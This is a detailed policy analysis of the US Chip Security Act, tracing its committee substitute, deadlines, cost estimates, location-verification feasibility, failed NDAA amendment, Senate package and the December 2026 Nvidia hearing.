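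Section 6(c) of the substitute would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and user. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory because it would help enforcement and could help governments verify a future treaty on AI. The enforcement argument is good, since a smuggler who sells the same batch of chips through several companies is easier to catch if one office can see every transfer. But a complete list of the world's advanced AI chips would also be valuable to foreign spies, and BIS would have to protect it for years with a small staff.

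### When the duties would begin

The table shows the deadlines under each version if the president had signed it on December 20, 2026. The deadlines for further mechanisms assume that Commerce used all the time allowed for its study.

| Step | Introduced bill | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Main security requirement | June 18, 2027 | December 20, 2027 |
| Reporting duty | June 18, 2027 | December 20, 2027 |
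| Study of further mechanisms | December 20, 2027 | December 20, 2028 |
| Further mechanisms | December 20, 2029 | December 20, 2030, if at all |

Commerce could act sooner at every stage. If it finished the study in six months, for example, the two-year period for further mechanisms would start then. It could also miss the deadlines, as agencies often do, since the clauses contain no penalty for lateness.

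The committee's version delays the main requirement by 185 days. Epoch AI's median estimate was that smugglers moved 280,000 chips to China in 2025. If smuggling continued at that rate, they would move about 142,000 more during the delay. Without the delay, the requirement would still not have stopped all of those shipments, because it would not apply to chips exported before it took effect and some smugglers would find ways around it.

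The several extra months would let Commerce consult the public and three other departments, and let exporters arrange audits. Under the 180-day deadline, Commerce would have had to rush the consultation or skip part of it, and companies could have challenged a hasty rule in court.

The committee's version sets the same deadline for the main requirement and the final rule on reporting, so if Commerce published everything on the last day, companies would have no time to prepare. For the system to work, the Secretary would have to publish the rule well before December 2027.

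The committee approved a text that gave the Commerce Department a year, but the sponsors seemed to want faster action. Six days before the markup, Cotton and Huizenga had asked the department to start requiring anti-diversion technology without waiting for the bill.

### What the government would spend

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated on May 1, 2026, that the committee's version would cost BIS $12 million from 2026 through 2031. The bill provides no money, so Congress would have to supply it through separate spending laws.

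CBO expected the bill to require ten more full-time employees at an average cost of $240,000 each, or $2.4 million a year. They would finish the regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare the required reports. That is less than 1 percent of the budget Kessler requested for the whole bureau in 2025.

CBO's list of tasks does not include running a network of landmark servers, which CSIS estimates would cost more each year than all ten employees. CBO's figure therefore fits a system in which companies run the checks and BIS deals with the results. Running its own pings would make Commerce less dependent on companies with a stake in the results, but it would require considerably more money.

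Ten people is also a small staff to judge whether audits, attestations and software from many companies are trustworthy and then follow up on reports of missing chips. BIS had already asked for more enforcement agents for its existing duties. If the new staff could not investigate the reports, the bill would produce better information about smuggling without much more enforcement.

CBO also predicted that the government would deny more export licenses and that "very few" additional people and entities would face penalties. It estimated that both revenues and direct spending would change by less than $500,000 through 2036. The maximum fine for a single illegal sale of $1 million in chips is $2 million, so CBO evidently did not expect the bill to lead to many large fines. The bill could still work, since a rule that deters smugglers also produces few fines, and many of the smugglers it catches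 would be abroad, where fines are hard to collect.

In its estimate, CBO concluded that H.R. 3447 would impose duties on private companies, but that their cost would fall below the 2026 threshold of $214 million under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act. That law requires CBO to tell Congress when a bill would impose such duties and whether their cost would exceed the threshold.

That conclusion covers only the duty of unlicensed companies to give Commerce information on request, and they would already have most of that information. It leaves out the cost of securing the chips. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a license, and nobody is entitled to one, so CBO treats new license conditions as terms that a company accepts in return for permission to export. CBO would leave out the cost of those conditions even if it reached billions of dollars, so the estimate is not evidence that the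 bill would be cheap for Nvidia or its customers.

### Is the technology ready?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's measures "potentially infeasible", which does not necessarily conflict with Foster's account of what Nvidia told him privately. The association speaks for many companies, and Nvidia may have secure keys and firmware that some of the others lack. An engineer who calls a feature possible may also mean only that it would work on a cooperative customer's chips, while a company's lawyers have to ask whether it would work in thousands of data centers, against people trying to defeat it, with penalties for failure. Foster's account is fair evidence that Nvidia could build the feature, but weak evidence of how reliably it would work under those conditions.

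The association also called the measures "untested", which overlooked the working prototype on Nvidia's H100. But the prototype did not show how often chips would miss their checks with millions in use, or whether a well-funded smuggler could extract a chip's key.

ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper published before the markup, argues that the principles of location verification are simple. It predicts that location verification will become the main method of monitoring, even though exporters would have several options. GeoComply sells location verification, so it stands to gain from a mandate. Its experience also applies only partly to AI chips, which need the timing method, whereas phones and laptops can use satellite positioning.

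The industry's "potentially infeasible" objection is a poor reason to reject the rewritten bill. Commerce could require only feasible techniques, and if it found that pings were not ready, it could accept audits or attestations. Those methods are clearly feasible, since companies already count their inventory and certify facts to regulators. The objection is a better argument for letting companies use audits instead of pings, a choice that would greatly affect how well the law worked.

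If Congress enacts this wording, the dispute will be about whether the method was ready on one particular day. Companies that dislike pings will have a reason to say it was not, and they know far more about their chips than Commerce does. Foster's account would help the department only if Nvidia's engineers repeated it on the record.

A public trial could settle much of the disagreement. Commerce could ask several data centers to run the software for a few months, secretly move some of the chips, and put others behind devices that try to answer for them. The results would show how many moved chips the system caught and how many false alarms it raised. Both the bill's supporters and its opponents need these figures, but neither side has published any.

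### Critics who wanted a tougher bill

In a November 2026 post, Rehman objected that the committee had made the bill too weak. The post includes a disclaimer that Rehman has no legal experience and had not researched the subject deeply, but its criticisms are based on the substitute's text.

One criticism is that the deadlines are too long. Rehman thought AI was advancing so fast that basic protections might arrive too late if they began only in December 2027. In Rehman's worst case, improved mechanisms would arrive about four years after enactment, but even that is too optimistic, because Commerce might never require them.

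Rehman assumed that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association had lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga's remark about industry feedback makes this more likely, but it does not show that the association asked for longer deadlines.

The other criticism concerns audits. The substitute lists "periodic" on-site audits as an acceptable mechanism, and Rehman points out that "periodic" does not require surprise visits. If a data center knows when the auditors will come, it can arrange what they see. For this reason, nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at short notice.

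The point about the wording is fair, but Commerce could fix the problem without Congress. The quoted definition does not prevent the department from accepting only unannounced audits. The department would need the cooperation of data centers abroad, since American auditors cannot enter a building in Malaysia without permission. Exporters could secure that cooperation by writing a right of entry into their sales contracts.

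A surprise visit would help most against a smuggler who would otherwise borrow real servers for the day. It would help less against dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case, because a smuggler could leave them on the racks all year. To detect dummy servers, an auditor would have to have each chip authenticate itself with its secret key, as in a ping check.

An auditor would not need to test every chip. If one in ten of the machines at a site were fakes and the auditor tested 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one fake would be about 96 percent:

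1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only one in a hundred were fake, the chance would fall to about 26 percent, and the auditor would need to test about 300 machines to get back to 95 percent. Such an audit could also cover data centers with no outside connection, which pings cannot reach. But the word "periodic" does not require anything so thorough, and a company that only counted labeled boxes once a year could argue that it had met the definition.

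## The House and the fiscal 2027 defense bill

In June 2026, Huizenga tried again to add the chip measure to the annual defense bill, this time after a committee had approved the measure 42–0. He proposed it as an amendment to H.R. 8800, the House's NDAA for fiscal 2027, but the House Rules Committee did not allow it to be considered on the floor. The bill that the House passed on July 22 appears to contain no chip-tracking requirement.

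According to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026), members had until 5 p.m. on June 18 to file amendments to Rules Committee Print 119–33, the text that the Armed Services Committee had approved. Huizenga's proposal was number 154 on the list. Its only cosponsor was Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who had helped introduce the original bill.

The amendment was in its third version by the time the Rules Committee acted. A revised copy is time-stamped 8:43 p.m. on June 28, the evening before the committee approved its first set of terms for the debate.

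### An assessment first, then a requirement

The amendment would first require Commerce to start studying, on the day the defense bill became law, which mechanisms could reliably show that someone had illegally diverted a chip. Commerce would also have to estimate the mechanisms' costs, develop incentives for companies to adopt them, and recommend a set. The recommended mechanisms would have to detect smuggling effectively, be technically feasible and cost-effective, and protect American technology leadership.

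Commerce would have 210 days to report the results to Congress. The report would list the mechanisms the department planned to propose and include a plan for introducing them. As in the original bill, it would also include any recommendations for loosening export rules on chips with good enough protection.

A binding requirement would follow. The bill text sets the deadlines below. The dates assume that the president signs the defense bill on December 20, 2026, and that Commerce uses all the time allowed.

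| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | July 18, 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days after enactment | September 16, 2027 |
| Final rule and binding requirement | 1 year after enactment | December 20, 2027 |
| First assessment of improved mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | December 20, 2028 |
| Requirement to use improved mechanisms, if Commerce chooses | 2 years after that assessment | December 20, 2030 |

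Both the June amendment and the version that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March would allow one year for the main requirement to take effect. The March version had no opening study, according to published descriptions. The June amendment would set aside seven months of that year for one, leaving 60 days to turn the findings into a proposed rule and 95 days to collect comments and finish it. That is a tight schedule for a small office, but companies would see a draft three months before they had to comply.

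### How much Commerce would have to require

The study would also affect what Commerce had to require. By the one-year deadline, the department would have to require that exported chips have a mechanism, but only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that it made in its own report to Congress.

If Commerce concluded that pings were not yet cost-effective and recommended yearly audits instead, it could require only audits. It probably could not avoid a requirement altogether, because the amendment tells it to recommend a set of mechanisms. But if it found that no set met every test, or if the report was late, a company could argue that there were no recommendations to base the requirement on.

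There is a good argument for studying the options first, because neither side has published figures on how reliable pings are, and seven months is enough for a modest trial. But the amendment does not require a trial. It also still requires techniques to be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so a method that engineers got working during the study might not qualify for the first rule.

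The June amendment weakened the measure more directly by making a reporting requirement optional. The March version required Commerce to make companies report any chip whose mechanism failed to confirm that it had not been diverted, but under the amendment the final rule "may include" that requirement. Commerce could therefore require every exporter to check its chips without requiring any of them to tell the government when chips stopped responding.

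Commerce would probably have included a reporting duty anyway, since the checks would be of little use to investigators without one. It could also have asked for the information directly, because the amendment would let it demand information for its records from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips, including Nvidia. But officials would have to know when to ask, and an administration that wanted a light rule could legally have left the reporting duty out.

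### Who would do what

Under the amendment, Commerce would have to use the proposed rule to ask the public which companies the requirement should cover, how they should share information securely, and how they should notify the government. These questions matter because the company that runs the location checks may not be the one that holds the export license.

Commerce would also have to explain how the rule would work in countries with data privacy or data localization laws, which can require companies to keep certain data inside the country. Otherwise, a data center might have to either break local law or fail an American check.

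The amendment lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies based on the risk of diversion. For example, Commerce could accept certifications from some and require pings from others.

The certification rules are looser than in Huizenga's 2025 draft, which accepted certifications only from companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. The June text adds any entity that Commerce considers reliable, so a foreign cloud company could certify its own chips. American companies would have to show that they kept continuous and secure control of the hardware, including during repair and disposal. That requirement does not mention the newly eligible foreign companies, so Commerce would have to decide what to ask of them. Front companies would want to certify themselves, so the rules' effectiveness would depend heavily on how carefully Commerce chose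 which entities to accept.

The requirement would cover only diversion to a "destination of concern", meaning any country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. The opening study would also cover ways to detect when someone had illegally "accessed" a chip. The requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States, so smugglers who bought chips there could still avoid the checks.

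### A narrower waiver and a report on China's missiles

Huizenga kept a waiver but made it harder to use than the one in his 2025 draft. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and then find all of the following:

- the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness
- they were inconsistent with US national security interests
- Commerce's other export control powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips that lacked such mechanisms

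Commerce would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice, up from seven, along with a detailed quantitative analysis. The notice period would give opponents time to object publicly or pressure the department. Congress would still have no vote on the waiver, and the text sets no expiration date for it.

The amendment's last provision would require the Pentagon to report on the use of AI by China's Rocket Force, the branch of the Chinese military that operates land-based missiles. The report would have to cover the force's use of advanced chips from the United States and its allies. It would be due within 180 days of enactment and every year after that.

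This has little to do with tracking exports, and Huizenga may have added it to tie the measure more closely to defense. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, made a similar addition to his amendment on chipmaking tools. According to House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026), the amendment nearly matched a text that the Foreign Affairs Committee had approved, but also called for a Pentagon assessment of China's military use of AI. House rules generally require an amendment to concern the same subject as the bill, which is easier to argue if the amendment gives the Pentagon a task. The Rules Committee can waive the requirement, so the additions may also have been meant to persuade its members.

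### The Rules Committee's decision

They did not persuade the committee. Its list labels amendments "Made in Order" if the House could consider them. Huizenga's amendment is instead labeled "Revised", which means only that he changed the text after filing it.

The list labels withdrawn amendments "Withdrawn", and number 154 does not have that label, so the committee evidently refused Huizenga's amendment in 2026. In 2025, it was unclear whether he had withdrawn his proposal or the committee had refused it.

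That decision meant Huizenga's amendment could not be offered in either of the usual ways, alone or as part of a group. Under the committee's rule for the debate, members could offer only the amendments that it had listed. The chairman of the Armed Services Committee could group amendments for a single vote, but only ones from the same list. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists up to 10 minutes of debate for an amendment offered alone and up to 40 minutes for a group.

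The Rules Committee can also write a provision into a bill without a separate vote. For H.R. 8800, it used that power to attach a bill on voter eligibility but not the chip measure. The base text was still Print 119–33, which probably had no section on chip security, since Huizenga proposed adding one.

The House passed the bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Darin LaHood, one of the original sponsors of the Chip Security Act, secured a different chip measure in the bill. It bans the Pentagon from buying certain silicon carbide semiconductors made in China, whereas the Chip Security Act concerns sales by American companies.

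### Why the amendment may have failed

The committee gave no public reason in its list, but it treated similar proposals the same way. It refused at least 14 other amendments on Commerce's export controls. Several would have dealt with problems that the chip measure left alone:

| Lead sponsor | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Brian Mast | Require licenses to export certain chips |
| Mike Lawler | Extend export controls to remote access |
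| Sydney Kamlager-Dove | Increase the number of export control officers abroad to 30 |
| Keith Self | Raise civil penalties for export violations |
| Ryan Mackenzie | Allow 10 years instead of five to bring enforcement cases |
| Tom Kean | Reward and protect people who report violations to BIS |

Lawler's amendment might have helped address the rental of restricted chips in foreign data centers by Chinese companies, a practice that location checks cannot detect. Kamlager-Dove's amendment, which Huizenga cosponsored, provided for as many officers as the head of BIS had wanted in 2025. Self's amendment provided for higher fines, which the bureau's head of enforcement had requested.

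Weak support does not explain these refusals well. The House had already passed Lawler's measure as a separate bill by 369 to 22. Mast's amendment had 36 cosponsors when he first filed it, including Huizenga and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, although a later version listed only Mast. Mast also probably did not block the whole group to protect his committee's authority, since his own amendment was among those refused.

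The committee did allow some amendments on subjects outside the Armed Services Committee's jurisdiction. One would renew the Defense Production Act, which falls under the Financial Services Committee. Another, from Huizenga, dealt with sharing missile technology with Australia and the United Kingdom, a Foreign Affairs Committee matter.

The pattern suggests that the committee, or the Republican leaders who guide it, wanted to keep export controls in particular out of the floor debate. They may have wanted to avoid a public fight with the White House or the chip industry, or to leave the subject to the final negotiations. The public record does not show which, and it contains no sign of a specific objection to Huizenga's text.

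The committee had a second chance to include the amendment after the House rejected the first rule for the debate on June 30, by 198 to 224. That vote delayed the defense bill for three weeks. The committee approved a new rule on July 20, and the House adopted it the next day by 214 to 211. After the House adopted the new rule, the list still showed Huizenga's amendment as "Revised".

### What the House brought to the negotiations

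The House bill therefore had no chip-tracking provision going into the talks with the Senate. House negotiators could accept, reject or ask for changes to any such provision in the Senate's bill. If neither bill contained one, negotiators from both chambers would have to agree to add it.

Negotiators can more easily drop a provision that only one chamber supports. They dropped the Senate's GAIN AI Act the year before, but the White House had also opposed it, so the precedent shows only that the House could reject a Senate chip measure without giving up anything its own members had passed.

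The sponsors were still in a better position than in 2025, when no committee had approved the bill and Huizenga's draft was unfinished. By July 2026, the negotiators had two fairly complete House texts to work from, one of which the Foreign Affairs Committee had approved unanimously. House members never had a chance to vote on the idea on the floor, so the lack of a floor vote did not show that most of them opposed it.

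But the two texts would produce different laws. The March version, which the committee had approved, included a firm duty to report chips that failed their checks. The June amendment was written for a defense bill, but it made that duty optional and tied the main requirement to Commerce's own recommendations. Negotiators who wanted to satisfy the chip industry could use the June wording and accurately call it the House sponsor's latest proposal.

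## The Senate and the final negotiation over the fiscal 2027 defense bill

The House's defense bill had no chip-tracking provision, so the Chip Security Act's chances depended largely on the Senate. On July 14, 2026, news broke that senators planned to add the act and two other chip export bills to their version of the defense bill. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on that plan, but by December 3 leaders of both chambers had agreed to put all three bills in the final text.

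### A Senate bill that stalled

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill, S. 4784, by 18 to 9 on June 10 and reported it to the full Senate five days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The news item that Senator Jim Banks's office republished on July 15 cited "multiple sources" as saying that the chip bills would be added afterward through a manager's amendment, but it gave no number for the amendment. The same kind of package had carried the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

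On the same day the news broke, the Senate refused to start debating the defense bill. Its leaders needed 60 votes to move ahead and got 50, with 46 against. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost, and there is no sign that the chip measures influenced the vote. The majority leader kept the option of trying again, but the Congressional Research Service had recorded no further steps as of July 24. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still using the committee's text as the Senate version in their comparison with the House bill.

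Banks's announcement, carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), was premature because the Senate had not yet taken up the defense bill and so could not have adopted an amendment to it. He had only secured his bill's inclusion in a proposed amendment, which the Senate could still reject or never consider.

The proposal still strengthened the bills' position. According to the July news item, their inclusion signaled broad support among senior senators. Negotiators could also use the amendment even if it never received a vote.

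In 2025, the Senate passed a defense bill containing the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators left the act out of the final version. The 2026 chip bills had weaker formal backing in the Senate than the GAIN AI Act did, but more support among the people who control the final text.

### The two companion bills

The AI Overwatch Act (S. 4456 in the Senate) would ban sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China and other "countries of concern" for a fixed period, and would let Congress review licenses for other advanced chips before exports begin. According to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), Commerce would have to make certifications and give Congress 30 days' notice before approving such a license. The bill would also speed up trusted American companies' exports to allies.

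The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would have banned sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The version in the Senate package cut the ban to 18 months. If the president signed the defense bill on December 20, 2026, and the ban started that day, it would end in June 2028 instead of December 2028. Commerce already refuses to license Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would mainly keep the administration from reversing that policy before it expired.

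The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China. According to Faisal, the companies most affected would be ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, whose governments would have 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. Negotiators replaced an earlier version's ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission first.

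The package would also deal with Chinese companies' rental of chips in foreign data centers, which location checks cannot detect. The AI Overwatch Act now includes language on this kind of remote access, backed by Senator David McCormick, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act.

Each bill could also make the other more necessary. A firm ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would leave smuggling as the only way to own them there and make detection more valuable. Chinese buyers can now seek H200s legally, but Congress could prevent those sales too by blocking licenses within the 30 days it has to do so.

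Bundling the bills carried a risk for the Chip Security Act. The White House had fought the GAIN AI Act because it would have restricted sales that the administration wanted to allow, and the AI Overwatch Act would also restrict such sales. A dispute over the AI Overwatch Act could delay or defeat the whole package. Negotiators could also drop that bill and keep the other two, since each bill works without the others.

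### Which version of the Chip Security Act?

Nobody had published the negotiated wording by December 6, and public descriptions of it differ. *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco's July statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a requirement for "location-verification mechanisms". Faisal's December 4 article, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring".

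If the later description is accurate, the compromise is probably based on one of the House texts rather than on S. 1705, the Senate's bill, even though it would enter the defense bill through the Senate. S. 1705 calls for location verification and has no inventory option. The House committee's March version accepts audits and attestations, and Huizenga's June amendment to the defense bill is similarly flexible.

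The three texts differ on points that the December description does not settle:

| Provision | S. 1705, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that can show illegal diversion | The same, as far as Commerce's own study recommends |
| Deadline | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reports to BIS | License holders must report moved chips and tampering | Commerce must require reports of failed checks | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
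| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The reporting duty is probably the most important of these. If the final text allowed inventory monitoring and left reporting optional, Commerce could comply by requiring companies to count their chips once a year and keep the results to themselves. Such a law would be much weaker than the one most of the bill's supporters have described. If the March wording on reports survived, companies would at least have to tell BIS when an inventory came up short.

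Negotiators had already changed the other two bills, so they may have changed this one too. They could have combined the House texts, for example by keeping the opening study from the June amendment and the firm reporting duty from the March version.

### Who had to agree

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) on October 6 to the four leaders of the Armed Services committees, who decide what goes into the final bill. They would normally want the consent of the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees before adding export controls.

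The House Foreign Affairs Committee was unlikely to object, since it had approved versions of all three bills. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had led the Senate effort with Banks. The position of Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, was less clear. He had not held a markup of the Chip Security Act or said publicly that he supported it.

Party leaders also had to accept the package, and according to Faisal, House and Senate leaders did so before Scott. For the House this was a change from July, when its Rules Committee kept Huizenga's amendment and other export control proposals off the floor. Republican leaders may have always preferred to settle export controls in the final talks, or they may have changed their minds during the autumn.

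On December 3, Politico reported that Scott had "for the first time signaled his support" for the chip bills, according to an excerpt in Political Wire. Politico called his support a significant endorsement. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

Scott had no general objection to using the defense bill for his committee's business. In December 2025, the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) listed three measures the committee had placed in the final fiscal 2026 defense bill: Scott's own bill on foreign land purchases near military bases, an extension of the Defense Production Act, and limits on American investment in China. So his long silence on the chip bills probably reflected doubts about the bills themselves or the politics around them.

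### The November controversy

Scott endorsed the bills during a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, and returned the same month. She is a former head of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that American officials had been investigating over its Nvidia chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of having connections to Chinese intelligence (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

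CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reported that Huang testified the affair lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026. He said that he had seen no sign that she might be linked to China's security service and that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed also denies smuggling, and the relationship is not evidence that any chips went missing.

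For more than a year, Nvidia had told Congress that it followed the rules and knew of no diversion, and lawmakers without technical staff had little basis for disputing this. Senators found these assurances harder to accept after learning that the person giving them had not disclosed a tie to a customer under investigation. At the hearing, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight".

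The Chip Security Act would provide only part of that oversight. Under every published version, Nvidia or the exporters could end up running the checks, so Commerce would still rely on companies to report honestly unless it ran its own. A senator who had lost confidence in Nvidia would have reason to want government audits of the results, which the published texts allow but do not require.

Senior senators had accepted all three bills by July, and 21 senators had cosponsored the Chip Security Act by the end of June, so the scandal did not create the coalition behind the bills. It more likely weakened the remaining resistance. Nvidia was in a poor position to lobby, and a chairman who blocked the bills that week would have had to explain why he was siding with the company. Scott signed off shortly before opening the hearing, which supports this reading but does not prove it.

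### The hearing of December 3

The Banking Committee questioned Huang in public for nearly four hours. Two days earlier, House lawmakers had questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

Scott asked about smuggling, and Huang replied, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and expressed "great confidence" that its customers did not send chips to China.

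Those statements can all be true. *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Huang blamed a supply chain with many tiers. A company can therefore trust every direct customer and still not know who ends up with its chips.

Huang's explanation is a fairly good argument for the Chip Security Act. If chips are smuggled several sales after they leave Nvidia, screening the first buyer will not stop it, but a check on the chip itself works no matter how many resellers have handled it. Huang's admission does not settle how much smuggling there is, and Chris Miller had challenged the bill's premise on that point a year earlier.

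Touchberry (2026) reports in *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports* that senators of both parties rejected Huang's account of Nvidia's role. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance, not naivety. Pete Ricketts, who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, questioned Huang's credibility and called for the committee to subpoena Nvidia's board.

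In his opening statement, Scott named three ways around export controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access. He said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Chip Security Act deals with the first two, and the remote access language in the AI Overwatch Act deals with the third.

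Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China and said he had "friends in the Trump administration" who stood to profit. She asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall." He also said that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement body had asked him to preserve or hand over records.

If that is right, the government had not yet asked Nvidia's chief executive about a problem it had been prosecuting for at least a year, though investigators may have spoken to others at the company. The exchange points to a limit of the bill. Location checks could show BIS that thousands of chips had stopped responding, but someone would still have to investigate.

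Warren simplified the three bills when she said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" so that officials could tell which country it went to. The Chip Security Act covers only advanced AI chips, and the House versions require a mechanism that can show illegal diversion to certain countries. A company could meet that requirement without knowing where each chip is at every moment.

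Banks confronted Huang about the previous year's fight over the GAIN AI Act, saying that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Faisal reports that Huang did not recall the comment. Banks's question implies that Huang had expressed some support for Banks's legislation, but the exchange is not enough to show that Nvidia had endorsed the AI Overwatch Act. It also did not concern the Chip Security Act.

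Nvidia had less to lose from a ban than before. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling licensed H200s there, although it earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. A ban on Blackwell sales would cost it nothing immediately, because it already cannot make them.

After the questioning, the committee turned to the Commerce Department, which would have to carry out the Chip Security Act. Thom Tillis, another cosponsor of the bill, moved to authorize a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear on December 17, and the committee approved the motion by voice vote. Tillis said Lutnick's reluctance had already led to "two more holds for Commerce positions", meaning senators were delaying nominees to the department. Lutnick wrote on X that he would attend.

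### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that its Fleet Intelligence software would become mandatory for foreign "neoclouds", newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits.

This was a large change in Nvidia's position. In August 2025, it had accepted software features that were optional and under the user's control. The new policy makes the software a condition of doing business for one group of customers. The policy also supports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia privately told him tracking was feasible, since a company is unlikely to require software that it expects to fail.

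Nvidia's policy leaves out many of the buyers that worry Congress, but it has advantages that opponents of the bill could use to argue that a mandate is now unnecessary. Nvidia can update its software faster than Commerce can rewrite a rule, and it can refuse to supply a customer that will not cooperate.

Grunewald and Fist thought smugglers in 2024 probably relied on shell companies and resellers rather than on cloud companies serving as fronts. A rule for neoclouds would cover those fronts, but it would cover a shell company only if that company presented itself as a cloud provider. Nvidia would also find it hard to apply the rule to a neocloud that bought its servers from a reseller.

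A company policy also creates no legal duty to tell BIS about missing chips, and Nvidia could relax it once Congress lost interest. Competitors would not have to follow it, so a neocloud that disliked tracking could buy another American company's chips, and Nvidia could lose sales for being stricter. A mandate would remove that disadvantage, so Nvidia now has a commercial reason to want some version of the bill.

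The announcement could strengthen the law if Congress passes it. Huizenga's amendment, on file with the House Rules Committee, keeps the earlier versions' condition that techniques be feasible on the date of enactment. If the final text keeps it too, companies that oppose tracking will have to argue that it was infeasible in December 2026, which will be difficult after the largest supplier began requiring it in November.

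Nvidia would also be well placed to influence the rule. Commerce might accept Fleet Intelligence as a qualifying mechanism, since customers would already be using it. That would save time and money, but the department would first need to test whether a smuggler could defeat the software, because an announcement is not evidence that it would work against one.

### The White House, Beijing and business groups

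The White House does not appear to have publicly backed the three bills by December 3. The July news item that Banks's office republished had suggested that including them in the Senate package might force the administration to state its views.

The administration's record is mixed. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification, and officials gave technical help with the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act. The administration was much less likely to welcome the AI Overwatch Act, which Bloomberg Government predicted in January would cause a rift with the president's team over H200 sales.

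President Trump also supported Huang personally. Huang disclosed at the hearing that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence from Nvidia. Mollman and Feldman reported that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about Huang's return. These contacts gave Nvidia access to the people who could ask negotiators to change the chip bills, but they do not show that the White House would oppose the bills.

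Senator Tom Cotton, the bill's Senate sponsor, planned to push an Nvidia probe even if it implicated President Trump, according to a December 3 Political Wire headline.

Soon after the July reports, Beijing condemned the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That complaint applies best to the MATCH Act, which would put pressure on Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and least to the Chip Security Act, which would help enforce existing limits. China's more specific objection to tracking dates from 2025, when its regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. If the final text covers licensed sales to China, suspicion of backdoors could discourage Chinese customers from buying tracked chips.

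Technology companies opposed all three bills, though according to the July news item, the lobbying differed from bill to bill. On June 18, six companies that specialize in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act, according to Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that the bill would make American chip companies more competitive and close gaps in export controls.

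Semiconductor lobbyists had argued instead that the requirements would hold back a booming industry. The six companies behind the letter could win business from a mandate, and chipmakers would have to pay for it. The letter is better evidence that companies exist to do the work than that exporters would benefit from it.

### Where the bill stood on December 6, 2026

Congress had not released the final text of the defense bill by December 6, though Bloomberg had reported that it could come out as soon as that week. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed texts from the House stage but no compromise text with the Senate. The evidence that the final bill would include the Chip Security Act therefore came from news reports of an agreement, and negotiators could still revise the act or remove it.

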